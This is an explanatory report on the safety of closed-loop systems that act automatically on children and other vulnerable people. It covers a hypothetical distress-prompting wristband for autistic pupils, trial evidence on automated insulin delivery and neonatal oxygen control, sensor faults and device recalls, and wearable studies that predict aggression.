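# Safety of AI systems that automatically intervene in the behaviour of children and other vulnerable people

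## What is a closed-loop intervention system, and where can it fail?

A closed-loop intervention system senses a person's state, acts on the person automatically, and senses the result before acting again, as a thermostat does for a room. Medicine has used such loops for years. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a closed-loop device as one that automatically adjusts or maintains some quantity in the patient's body by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. Examples include automatic insulin delivery, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and anaesthesia machines that dose by brain activity. Researchers now want to predict behaviour and respond to it automatically as well, and many of the people they have in mind are children,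 disabled people or patients who may be unable to object.

### Informing a carer, or acting on the child

KeepCalm, a smartphone app for schools, informs teachers but does not intervene itself. *Using Heart Rate and Behaviors to Predict Effective Intervention Strategies for Children* (Emezie, Kamel and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with five autistic pupils and their teachers in Philadelphia. Each pupil wore a heart-rate tracker, and the app compared each reading with that pupil's resting rate. When the heart rate reached 20% above rest, the app notified the teacher and suggested three strategies, ranked by how well they had worked for that pupil before. The teacher could then see what a heart-rate tracker doesn't register, such as that the pupil was laughing or had just won a game, so a wrong alert took only a moment of the teacher's attention.

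A system that intervenes automatically does not wait for an adult to check on the child. Its corrective action (a vibration, a spoken prompt, a change of dose) reaches the child whether or not the prediction was right, so the child is the first to be affected by a mistake. The advantage is speed. In the earlier studies that Emezie and colleagues review, heart rate rose by 22% to 29% on average before an episode of aggression or similar behaviour, and the warning came 58 to 80 seconds ahead. A teacher at the far end of a classroom could easily take that long to respond. Adults who know the child also cannot always predict an episode. In *Challenging Behaviors in Children with Nonverbal Autism*, a survey of 40 parents and professionals, 55% could not consistently anticipate such behaviour.

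### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a ten-year-old autistic pupil wears a wristband in class. Once a minute the band predicts whether the pupil is about to become distressed, and if so it vibrates for a few seconds. The pupil has practised responding to the vibration with a calming routine (putting down the pencil, breathing slowly and squeezing a cushion), so no adult has to do anything.

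The wristband design is plausible. Health researchers already build phone and watch programs that prompt people to move more, and *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, counts eleven that could act as often as once a minute, mostly by sound or vibration. For autism, a group at Vanderbilt University aims to build a device that alerts the wearer, who might then take a break or use a strategy chosen in advance, according to *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026). But these researchers want "decision support and not automation", and the wristband design goes a step beyond that.

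At 10:14 the band's sensors record pulse, movement, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The model is a program fitted to earlier recordings in which observers had marked when distress began. It uses the latest readings to estimate the probability that an episode will start within five minutes. Suppose the estimate is 0.7. A decision rule then determines whether the band acts on the prediction. *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, a paper on automatic health prompts, describes such a rule as a set of "if-then" statements. Here the rule is a single statement: if the probability is 0.6 or more, vibrate. The band therefore vibrates, and the pupil begins the routine, fails to notice, startles, or claws at the strap. At 10:15 the sensors take their next reading, which reflects both the pupil's reaction to the vibration and whatever was troubling the pupil at 10:14.

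A loop can fail in ways that a single alarm cannot, because the band's own action affects its next reading. If the vibration frightens the pupil, pulse and sweating rise, the model returns 0.8, and the band vibrates again, causing the state it is meant to relieve. Delay causes a less obvious failure. If the routine is working but the heart needs three minutes to slow, the band will vibrate twice more while the child is already doing what it prompted. For medical devices, the FDA expects manufacturers to measure this lag between delivery and response and to design for it.

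### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the system acts but no action was needed, as when the wristband vibrates while the pupil is happily drawing. A false negative occurs when the system fails to act before a real episode. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, and specificity is the share of non-events on which it does not act. If 20 readings in a month come just before real distress and the band vibrates at 15 of them, its sensitivity is 75%. If it stays still for 900 of 1,000 calm readings, its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 will make the band vibrate at more of the 20 but also at more of the 1,000, and raising it will have the opposite effect.

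Researchers often grade models by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen distress reading a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Vanderbilt group recorded 15 autistic children and teenagers with movement sensors, a lapel microphone and, for those who would wear it, a watch-like device on the wrist or ankle. With all the sensors combined, the AUC was 0.724 at the moment when a clinician first marked agitation, and 0.608 half a minute earlier. Most of the signal came from the microphone. For the seven children with full data from the watch-like device, the AUC using that device alone was 0.560, which suggests that a wristband without a microphone may detect agitation poorly.

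Two other studies report better results from the same kind of sensor. *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (Kartha, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.78 for predictions up to ten minutes ahead, using sensor bands on nine people aged 10 to 21 in special-education classes. *Predicting behavioral escalation in students with autism using physiological and movement data* (Lamb, Owens and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.2% accuracy in classifying the run-up to an episode in 30 pupils, with bodily changes appearing two to five minutes ahead. These figures are not directly comparable, because the groups predicted different things over different horizons. The scoring method also makes a large difference. When the Vanderbilt researchers randomly split neighbouring stretches of one recording between training and test data, their model's AUC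 rose from 0.724 to 0.994, because the test data then contained near-copies of the training data. All three groups worked from recordings, and none of them let a model act on a child.

An average also hides differences between individuals. In the Vanderbilt data, the model gave one boy high scores during many of his calm periods, so a band that used the same threshold for everyone would often have intervened when he was calm. A personal threshold might help him, but no threshold would work for another boy, whose scores hardly changed with his state.

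Errors are harder to count once the system acts. If the band vibrates and no episode follows, either the vibration prevented one or none was going to happen, and the record looks the same in both cases.

### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user here is someone less able to understand, refuse, report or stop a corrective action because of age, disability, illness or dependence. An adult whose watch buzzes for no reason can work out why, complain, change the setting or stop wearing it, but the pupil may be unable to do any of these things.

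Many autistic children have difficulty telling others how they feel. According to *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, 30% to 40% of autistic youths are minimally verbal, and those who speak fluently often have poor insight into their own emotions. Watching the child's face does not fully make up for this. *Beyond the Outburst*, a paper on irritability in autistic adults, cites evidence that autistic children's inner arousal may not match their outward expression, so an observer can miss serious distress. This is a good reason to use a sensor, but an equally good reason to worry about one that also intervenes, since an observer may also miss distress caused by the device's vibration.

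People often show refusal through behaviour rather than words. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* (Taylor, Peura and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that offered a wrist sensor to 77 autistic psychiatric inpatients aged 5 to 21, with encouragement, rewards and a choice of colourful sweatbands to cover it. Eighteen (23.4%) rejected it, took it off or showed distress, and 16 of those 18 were minimally speaking. Staff treated scratching at the device, turning away or hiding as possible signs of refusal. This sensor only took measurements. A band that also vibrates gives the child more to tolerate, and in the survey of parents and professionals, children with severe autism tolerated pressure on the skin less well than the others. A child who cannot say no may only be able to refuse by pulling the band off, and poor hand control or a locking clasp takes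 away even that option.

The signal also changes as children grow. In *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, which draws on about 1.45 million heart-rate readings from Korean hospitals, heart rate falls from birth to early adolescence. Suppose the band's maker sets an alarm at 108 beats a minute, 20% above a pupil's resting rate of 90. Two years later the pupil's resting rate is 80, so the alarm is now 35% above it, and the band misses episodes that it used to catch.

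The definition also includes dependence on the adults in charge. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools, partly because of the imbalance of power there. The Act exempts medical and safety uses, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission reads this exemption narrowly: therapeutic uses need a certified medical device, and general stress monitoring does not qualify. A school in the EU therefore could not buy the wristband as a general wellbeing device.

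### Hazards from the patient, the device and its use

FDA guidance sorts the causes of harm in closed-loop devices into three classes. The guidance works well as a checklist for other systems, though it is not binding and gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It concerns bodily quantities, so it only loosely fits a wristband that targets "distress".

Patient-related hazards arise because people respond differently to the same treatment, and the same person responds differently from day to day. One pupil may find a vibration soothing while another finds it unbearable. The same pupil may respond differently after a bad night's sleep or when a new medicine raises their pulse. Exercise is the most obvious disturbance, and KeepCalm handles it by pausing its alerts once a pupil has moved vigorously for five seconds. But pacing, kicking and throwing are among the signs of agitation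 that the Vanderbilt group describes, so a wristband with the same pause could stop responding just when the pupil needs it.

The device-related hazards listed by the FDA are noise from movement, inaccurate sensors, broken communication, delays, security flaws, changes to parts from other suppliers, and an output that differs from what the control program ordered. On the wristband these would be a loose strap, a dropped wireless link, a prompt that arrives after the episode has begun, or a motor so weak that the pupil feels nothing while the software logs a vibration. Researchers can discard bad data afterwards, as Kartha and colleagues did with sessions in which the skin-conductance signal went flat or cut out. A band in use has to respond while the fault is happening, even if it only stops and tells an adult, and the guidance devotes a good deal of space to safety features for such moments.

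Use-related hazards come from how people use the device. The FDA mostly uses "user" to mean whoever operates the device, which in a classroom is the teacher as much as the pupil. A teacher who relies on the band may watch the pupil less, get worse at reading early signs, or develop automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. A substitute teacher may not know what the buzzing means, and two pupils' bands may get swapped at lunch. All of this can happen when the hardware and model work correctly, which is why the FDA recommends studying such devices with real users.

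### Why behaviour is harder to control than a blood value

Unlike an insulin system, which has a target glucose level, a distress system targets a state that somebody first has to define. The Vanderbilt study shows how difficult this is even for careful researchers. Its trained annotators agreed well on when signs of agitation appeared, but they could only mark when those signs became visible, and agitation has probably begun by then. A model that reacts ten seconds before the mark may therefore be right, but the usual scoring counts its reaction as a false positive.

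The sensor is also indirect. Medical devices can have the same problem. In the FDA's example, a device that gives oxygen to newborns must control the oxygen in their arterial blood but can only measure it through the skin. Engineers can check that measurement against a blood sample. For stress, the best check is usually to ask the person, and consumer watches do poorly when compared with people's answers. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) reports a study by Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues that found only a weak link between watch readings and students' own accounts of their stress. A notice from the University of Marburg, *new publication about ema*, suggests that this is likely because the watch cannot distinguish stress from happy excitement. One study in the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* found that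 a watch's stress score was associated with positive moods but not with agitated negative ones. Stress is even harder to measure in children. *Digital technologies for non-invasive stress detection, monitoring, and mitigation* (Nasser, Baslyman and Elferik, 2026) found 34 studies of stress technology for under-18s. The studies had no common way of inducing or measuring stress, and only a minority tried to reduce it.

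People may also disagree about what the system should correct. Dangerously low blood sugar is an uncontroversial target, but hand-flapping, rocking and other repetitive movements, often called stimming, are disputed. In *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, autistic adults overwhelmingly backed goals of safety and quality of life and clearly rejected reducing stimming as a goal. There is disagreement, too, about who should set the goals. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* cites survey work in which autistic respondents were much less willing than relatives and professionals to give parents and trained professionals the leading role. The disputed behaviours appear in training data as well. Kartha and colleagues labelled over 1,200 episodes of repetitive movement as challenging behaviour, along with about 700 of self-injury and about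 100 of aggression. A wristband trained on those labels could score well and still vibrate mostly in response to behaviour that many autistic adults would leave alone.

The typical loop speeds in the table vary widely. With school monitoring software, the loop closes only when an adult answers the alert.

| Kind of loop | What it senses | What it does | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin | Raises, lowers or stops the dose | Every few minutes |
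| Oxygen control for newborns | Oxygen saturation through the skin | Changes the oxygen in the breathing gas | Seconds |
| Nerve stimulator for walking | Movement of the leg or foot | Stimulates the nerve that lifts the foot | Within a step |
| Prompting wristband | Pulse, sweating, movement | Vibrates as a cue | About once a minute |
| School monitoring software | What pupils type and search for | Alerts an adult | Minutes to hours |
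| Chatbot that reacts to distress | The user's messages | Changes its reply, offers a helpline or alerts a parent | From the next reply |
| Automatic shock device | A blow to the head or similar movement | Gives an electric shock to the skin | Almost at once |

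## What do closed-loop medical devices show about acting automatically on children?

Automated insulin delivery and automatic oxygen control have the strongest evidence of any closed loops that act on children. Researchers have compared both with ordinary care in randomised trials, and many of the patients were too young to object or even to speak. The trials show that a machine can keep a child's glucose or oxygen closer to its target than adults can by hand. In the largest trial in newborns, however, better oxygen control did not improve survival or prevent serious illness.

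### How an automated insulin system works

Children with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day because their bodies make little or none of this hormone, which moves glucose from the blood into the cells. Without enough insulin, blood glucose rises and the body burns fat instead of glucose, which releases acids called ketones. A build-up of these acids, diabetic ketoacidosis, is a medical emergency. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which in severe cases brings on confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

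*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated insulin delivery system as having three parts. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every one to five minutes. A pump delivers rapid-acting insulin through a small tube called an infusion set. A control algorithm, running on the pump or a phone, forecasts glucose over the coming hours and adjusts the dose.

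Suppose a girl's last three readings, five minutes apart, are 130, 122 and 114 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Her glucose is falling by 8 every five minutes, so a straight-line forecast puts it at 66 in half an hour, below the usual lower limit of 70. The pump stops her background insulin now, because the insulin already under her skin will keep working for hours. If the next reading is 112, the fall has slowed, the forecast rises to 100, and the pump starts delivering again. Real algorithms also account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and many cap how much can be active at once.

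Older pumps paused insulin when they predicted low glucose but did not respond to high glucose. A full closed-loop system also raises the background insulin rate or gives small extra doses when glucose rises.

People still have to tell the system about meals. Food raises glucose faster than insulin injected under the skin can lower it, so a system that waited for the rise would always respond late. With most systems, the child or a carer counts the carbohydrate in each meal and enters it before eating. With the iLet, a US system, they enter only one of three meal sizes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*. A parent who enters a toddler's lunch in advance still has to guess whether the toddler will finish it. Engineers call such systems "hybrid" because they automate insulin delivery between meals and overnight.

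### What the insulin trials found

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). International targets for children are more than 70% of the day in that range and less than 4% below it. Trials also use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

The 2023 trial of Control-IQ, an algorithm that runs on a Tandem insulin pump, enrolled 102 children aged 2 to under 6. It assigned 68 to the automated system and 34 to their usual pump or injections, all with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% in the automated group and from 54.9% to 55.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day, and the children spent no more time with low glucose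 than before. Families started the system over a video link in 81% of cases.

The iLet trial assigned 112 young people aged 6 to 17 to the device and 53 to standard care, again for 13 weeks. HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.5% with the iLet and stayed at 7.8% with standard care. Participants with the poorest control at the start, an HbA1c of 9.0% or above, gained most. Their HbA1c fell to 7.9% with the iLet and stayed at 9.8% with standard care.

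The table shows these trials and other large ones, with figures from Edris and colleagues' review. "Points" are percentage points, and the last two columns count events in the automated group and then in the control group.

| System and ages | Children | Length | Gain over control | Severe hypoglycaemia | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, 2 to under 6 | 102 | 13 weeks | 12.4 points in range | 2 v 1 | 1 v 0 |
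| Control-IQ, 6 to 13 | 101 | 16 weeks | 11 points in range | 0 v 0 | 0 v 0 |
| CamAPS FX, 1 to 7 | 74 | Two periods of 16 weeks | 8.7 points in range | No excess | Reviews disagree |
| Cambridge algorithm, 6 to 18 | 133 | 6 months | HbA1c lower by 0.32 points | 4 v 3 | 2 v 0 |
| iLet, 6 to 17 | 165 | 13 weeks | HbA1c lower by 0.5 points; 10 points in range | No excess | No excess |
| Cambridge algorithm, newly diagnosed, 10 to 16 | 97 | 24 months | 10 points in range | 3 v 1 | 1 v 0 |

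Pooled results agree with the single trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich et al., 2025) combined 11 trials with 901 participants and found that time in range rose by 11.5 percentage points. For children under 7, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found a rise of 9.95 percentage points across three trials with 274 children. An algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes seems to handle the variation in young children well, although many doctors had expected them to benefit least because they need tiny doses, eat unpredictably and cannot report symptoms.

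Steiman de Visser and colleagues found that closed-loop systems increased time in the target glucose range by 19.7 percentage points overnight, compared with 8.5 during the day. At night nobody eats or runs about, and the adult who would otherwise adjust the dose is asleep. The loop therefore works best when there are few disturbances and the alternative is no supervision. A mid-morning classroom meets neither condition. Daytime automation still helps. Edris and colleagues cite a trial in 122 children before puberty in which running the system round the clock worked better than running it only in the evening and at night.

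Part of the benefit could have come from wearing a sensor, or from pausing insulin before blood sugar fell too low. A German trial tested this by having 38 children use a full system, a sensor with an ordinary pump, and a pump that could only pause insulin automatically. Adjusting the dose both up and down helped more than pausing alone. Compared with the pausing pump, the full system increased time in the target glucose range by 6 percentage points for preschoolers and 14 for schoolchildren.

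None of this helps when the loop isn't running. In the six-month Cambridge trial, families used one version of the hardware only 40% of the time because its phone casing kept failing, while families with the other version used it 93% of the time. The two versions used similar algorithms, so the faulty casing probably reduced the benefit to those children more than any weakness in the software did.

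Better glucose control also does not guarantee a better quality of life. Only two of the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues pooled measured quality of life, which was too few to combine. Edris and colleagues discuss a later trial in people aged 12 to 25 with poor glucose control, in which closed-loop devices lowered HbA1c by 0.77 points but left psychological measures unchanged.

### Why the trials cannot settle rare harms

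The evidence on ordinary low glucose is reassuring. Steiman de Visser and colleagues found that time below 70 mg/dL was about a third of a percentage point lower with automation. Zhang and colleagues found that it was 0.56 points higher in children under 7, or about eight minutes a day, which could easily be chance. Their time below 54 mg/dL, a more dangerous level, rose by about two minutes a day. That result was borderline and disappeared when the researchers left out any one of the three trials.

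Severe events are harder to judge because they are rare. Zhang and colleagues counted three cases of severe hypoglycaemia with automation and one without, and two cases of ketoacidosis with automation and none without. The statistical range for the odds of ketoacidosis with automation runs from about a fifth to 21 times the odds without it. One of the two ketoacidosis cases comes from the CamAPS FX trial, for which Edris and colleagues list none. The total is weak evidence because the two reviews disagree about one of only two cases.

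In the larger pool, Steiman de Visser and colleagues found eight ketoacidosis cases across six trials, seven of them in the automated groups. They calculated a risk ratio of 2.24, with a range of 1.13 to 4.42, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. Yet they state in their summary that automation did not increase adverse events. The range looks too narrow for eight cases. If the devices made no difference and the two groups were equal in size, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7 times in 100. The automated groups were also somewhat larger, so more cases would be expected in them by chance. The result doesn't establish that automation caused harm, but the split is uneven enough that the possibility shouldn't be dismissed.

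A plausible mechanism for the ketoacidosis is failed insulin delivery rather than a bad forecast. Edris and colleagues report that trial investigators attributed the cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as intended. If the tube kinks or slips out, the pump records a dose that never reaches the child. The FDA lists this kind of mismatch between ordered and actual output among device hazards. In the Control-IQ trial of preschoolers, 60% of the automated group had some adverse event, compared with 32% of the control group, mostly high glucose caused by infusion-set problems. A third of the children had been on injections before the trial, so many families were new to infusion sets, which makes it difficult to separate the risk of automation from the risk of wearing a pump.

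The trials in the 2025 pool were too small to detect rare harms reliably. They gave automated systems to 524 young people for an average of 31 weeks, or about 300 years of use in total. A fault that seriously harmed one child in 1,000 each year would most likely not have appeared. Jain and Upadhyay (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, reviewed 11 trials and also concluded that the populations were too small to assess rare events. Trial families also had training, frequent contact with staff and quick technical help, and in one trial the research team was in touch every week or two. Most clinics cannot offer that, so rare harms may be more common in everyday use.

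### Automatic oxygen control in newborns

A baby born three or four months early usually needs extra oxygen, and the right amount changes from minute to minute as the baby's breathing falters and recovers. Too little oxygen can damage the brain and gut or cause death, while too much can injure the lungs and cause retinopathy of prematurity, in which blood vessels in the eye grow abnormally and may cause blindness. Nurses turn a dial on the ventilator to try to keep the baby's oxygen saturation within a narrow range, often 90% to 95%. They also have other babies and many alarms to attend to, and in several studies cited by *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, babies were in the target range only 16% to 64% of the time.

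An automatic controller reads the saturation from a light sensor on the skin and adjusts the oxygen itself. Many use a method called proportional–integral–derivative control, which engineers also use for ovens and cruise control. It starts from the gap between the target and the reading, and adds up three terms:

oxygen setting = (a × the gap now) + (b × the gap added up over time) + (c × how fast the gap is changing)

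The *a* term responds to a drop in the baby's oxygen level as it happens. The *b* term raises the oxygen supply further if the level stays low, and the *c* term reacts early to a steep fall and eases off as the baby recovers. If designers set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* too high, the controller overshoots and gives too much oxygen to a baby who was short of it. Rule-based controllers follow a list of conditions instead. One allowed up to 20 changes an hour in its original version and up to 120 in its revised version.

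Automated oxygen controllers keep infants' blood oxygen in the target range for more of the time than manual control does. *Automated oxygen delivery for preterm infants with breathing difficulties*, a Cochrane review of 18 trials with 457 infants, found that they increased time in range by 13.5 percentage points over routine manual control. *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants* (Zhang, Du and Shi, 2024) pooled 16 trials and found a gain of 11.9 points, with far fewer manual adjustments. *Closed-loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a London trial of 40 infants, reported a median of 91% of time in range with the controller and 59% without it. Staff typically made no manual adjustments when the controller was on, compared with about ten when it was not.

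Automatic control may do better partly because the manual groups had too few nurses. When Cochrane's reviewers looked at trials that gave the manual group extra nurses, the gain fell to about 7 points and might have been due to chance, though only 19 infants took part. The benefit may also change over time. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025) describes a 28-day trial in which extremely premature babies on automatic control spent more time below the target in their first days, before the pattern reversed. That trial had 23 infants and stopped early. Most other trials lasted a day or less and would have missed such a change.

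Hardly any of these short trials could show whether automatic control improved the babies' health. None of the 18 trials in the Cochrane review measured deaths in hospital or later development, and only one, with 39 infants, reported severe eye disease. A separate trial of 69 ventilated infants did find less chronic lung disease and shorter ventilation with automatic control, which raised hopes for a larger trial.

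The larger trial, FiO2-C, enrolled 1,082 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks, in 32 intensive care units across China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Its results appeared in March 2026 in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026). Half the infants received automatic oxygen control in addition to routine adjustments by staff, and half received routine adjustments alone. The main outcome combined death, severe eye disease, chronic lung disease and necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease.

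| Outcome in FiO2-C | Automatic control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four outcomes | 39% | 41% |
| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |
| Chronic lung disease | 21% | 23% |
| Necrotising enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |

Every difference is small, and the overall result is consistent with chance, but it does not rule out a modest effect. The range around the estimate runs from 35% lower odds of a bad outcome to 24% higher. The trial's protocol, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*, set a target of 2,340 infants, but recruitment went poorly and the researchers stopped at fewer than half that number. A reduction of two percentage points would matter a great deal to parents, but a trial of this size could not reliably detect it.

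The effect of automatic oxygen control on children's later development is still unknown. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* names a second main outcome, death or impairment at two years of age, which the 2026 results do not include. The best available evidence is a comparison by Salverda, Oldenburger and colleagues (2023) of children born before and after one hospital unit made automatic control standard. It found no significant difference at two years, according to *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*. Other care may have changed between those periods, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect.

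Franz and colleagues saw no sign of harm from the controller. Serious adverse events were about as common in both groups, at 197 and 192. Four serious incidents involved the software, none with apparent harm to a baby, and the researchers recommend testing these algorithms before routine use. They conclude that long-term use to reduce staff workload might be considered safe. That is a reasonable argument for the device, but it differs from the hope that better control would save lives or sight.

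In FiO2-C, the controllers kept babies' oxygen saturation in range for longer, as designed, but the babies' health hardly changed. Showing that a closed-loop device meets its own target may therefore not show that it improves health. The case for targeting glucose is stronger, because a landmark trial more than thirty years ago showed that keeping glucose near normal reduces later damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Even so, none of the ten trials in Edris and colleagues' review followed children long enough to measure such damage. One pilot study of 44 teenagers reported more typical brain development after six months of automated insulin delivery, but it compared many brain measures and found no difference in HbA1c between the groups, so it needs repeating.

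Automatic control can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If a baby's lungs are getting worse, the controller supplies more oxygen and the saturation on the screen stays normal. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* raises the concern that this could delay urgent treatment. A nurse who has to keep turning up the oxygen by hand can tell that the baby may be getting worse. To make up for the loss of that sign, the controller in the London trial sounded an alarm when the oxygen supply rose 30% above the baby's baseline. Designers of other closed-loop systems could add a similar alert for when the system is intervening much more than usual, even if the measurement it controls is on target.

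### What happens when the sensor is wrong

A closed-loop device acts on its sensor's reading, so it can control a child's glucose only as well as the sensor measures it. Suppose a boy's glucose is a steady 150 mg/dL, which is slightly high but safe, and a faulty sensor reports half the true value, 75. If the readings then drift slightly downward, the algorithm predicts low glucose and stops his background insulin. The low-glucose alarm sounds, and his father gives him juice.

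The missing insulin and the juice now both raise his real glucose. When it reaches 220, the sensor shows 110, which is close to many systems' target. The pump returns to its normal background rate and makes no correction. After supper his real glucose is 340 and the display shows 170, still in range. Any dose the pump calculates from that reading will be too small. An alarm set for 250 won't sound until his real glucose reaches 500.

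If the sensor's readings drift further down, the pump withholds insulin again and for longer. Someone who injects insulin usually has a slow-acting dose still working, but a pump supplies only the rapid-acting kind, so a few hours without delivery can leave the body with almost none. Ketones then start to build up. The boy may be thirsty, tired or sick while the screen shows a glucose level that is normal or even low enough to need sugar. A finger-prick blood test would reveal the fault at once, but somebody has to suspect the sensor first. A three-year-old depends on an adult to do that, though a teenager may notice that the number doesn't match how they feel.

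In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods. The problem came from one production line and affected about 3 million sensors in the United States. According to the FDA's alert, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the fault as of 14 November, including 57 injuries and no deaths in the US. Abbott told users to stop using affected sensors and to rely on a blood test when a reading did not match their symptoms.

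The Libre 3 Plus can supply readings to several automated pumps, but the count covers everyone who wore the sensors, including people who dose by hand. It therefore does not measure the danger of automation. A person dosing by hand who trusts a falsely low reading may also skip insulin or eat sugar. Automation removes the chance to hesitate and repeats the error every few minutes.

A loop can also stop when its sensor and algorithm are both working. In 2024 the FDA put the recall of version 2.7 of an iPhone app in its most serious class. The app was for Tandem's t:slim X2, the pump used in the Control-IQ trials. It could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April. Most people would have thought of the app as an accessory, since it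 displayed data and let users give doses from a phone, and a safety review that covered only the dosing algorithm would have missed the fault.

False lows have the opposite effect in oxygen control, because the controller responds by giving more oxygen. In the London trial, each baby wore two saturation sensors, and the one connected to the ventilator usually read one or two points lower than the bedside monitor. The target band was four points wide, so two approved, working sensors on the same baby could differ by up to half its width.

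### Why these loops succeed

Unlike distress, the glucose and oxygen levels that closed-loop devices control can be checked with a blood test. Manufacturers can therefore count how often their sensors are wrong, and a regulator can order a correction when the errors become too large.

Doctors also know roughly what the dose does. More insulin lowers glucose and more oxygen raises saturation. The direction of these effects almost never changes, although their size varies between children and from day to day. A controller can therefore make a small change, wait for the result and adjust again, and developers can build simulated patients to test new insulin software. The effect of a vibration has no such reliable direction, because it may soothe one pupil and upset another.

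Finally, the old method still works when the machine stops. Nurses in the London trial could change the oxygen by hand at any time, and families can switch a pump to manual mode or inject insulin. Families often need to do this. In the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues reviewed, automation was in use 87% of the time on average, which leaves about three hours a day without it. The children were safe during those hours because an adult nearby had insulin, a blood test and the training to use both.

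## How well do assistive devices that prompt or correct behaviour and movement work?

A device that responds to behaviour or movement works only if its model detects the event and its automatic action helps the person. Researchers have mostly studied detection and automatic action in different groups of people. *Beyond the Outburst* reports that research on predicting outbursts with wearable sensors is almost exclusively in children, and that nearly all of it covers only prediction. Most trials of devices that also act have been in adults. The clearest benefits are in Parkinson's disease, where the sensor measures something close to the symptom and the effect often appears within seconds. For autistic children in distress, there is some evidence on detection but very little on how an automatic response affects them.

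### Predicting aggression and self-injury from a wristband

The best-known predictions of aggression come from a 2019 study by Matthew Goodwin, Tales Imbiriba and colleagues at Northeastern University, which followed 20 autistic psychiatric inpatients aged 6 to 17. A model used three minutes of pulse, sweating and movement data to predict aggression towards others within the next minute, with an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance). Models fitted to each patient separately averaged 0.84.

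The group's larger study, *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, enrolled 86 inpatients at four US hospitals. Eight could not wear the wristband and eight went home before being observed, which left 70 people aged 5 to 19. Over 497 hours, research staff recorded 6,665 episodes, of which about 60% were self-injury, 31% were tantrums or meltdowns, and 9% were aggression towards others. Every 15 seconds, the model estimated the chance of an episode in the next one, two or three minutes. The main result was an AUC of 0.80 "3 minutes before" the behaviour.

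That phrase can mislead because the model predicted that an episode would occur at some point within the next three minutes. A prediction counted as correct even if the episode began ten seconds later, so a carer might have nearly three minutes to act or almost no time.

Besides the sensor data, the model used the time since the person's last episode, which staff had recorded by hand and a wristband cannot supply. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (Romani, D'Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that without this information, the best AUC for people the model had not seen before fell from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than chance.

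If episodes come in bursts, that would explain the drop. One participant had 1,318 of the 3,983 self-injury episodes, and the median episode lasted about two seconds. A model with data on when the last episode ended can often predict another with little help from pulse or sweating. A classroom wristband would have that data only if an adult were already watching the child and logging every episode.

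Personal models also fell short of their early results. On sessions held out of training, the best averaged 0.74 for all behaviours combined and 0.56 for aggression towards others. The general model's score fell from 0.80 in participants' first three sessions to 0.64 in sessions 22 to 26, though few participants stayed long enough to reach those later sessions. The model in a band might therefore need refitting after several months.

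A school could not use any of these figures as an error rate. AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but how often a band would vibrate unnecessarily depends on the threshold chosen. The Northeastern group left that choice to later work with clinicians and carers, so the rate of unnecessary vibrations is not yet known.

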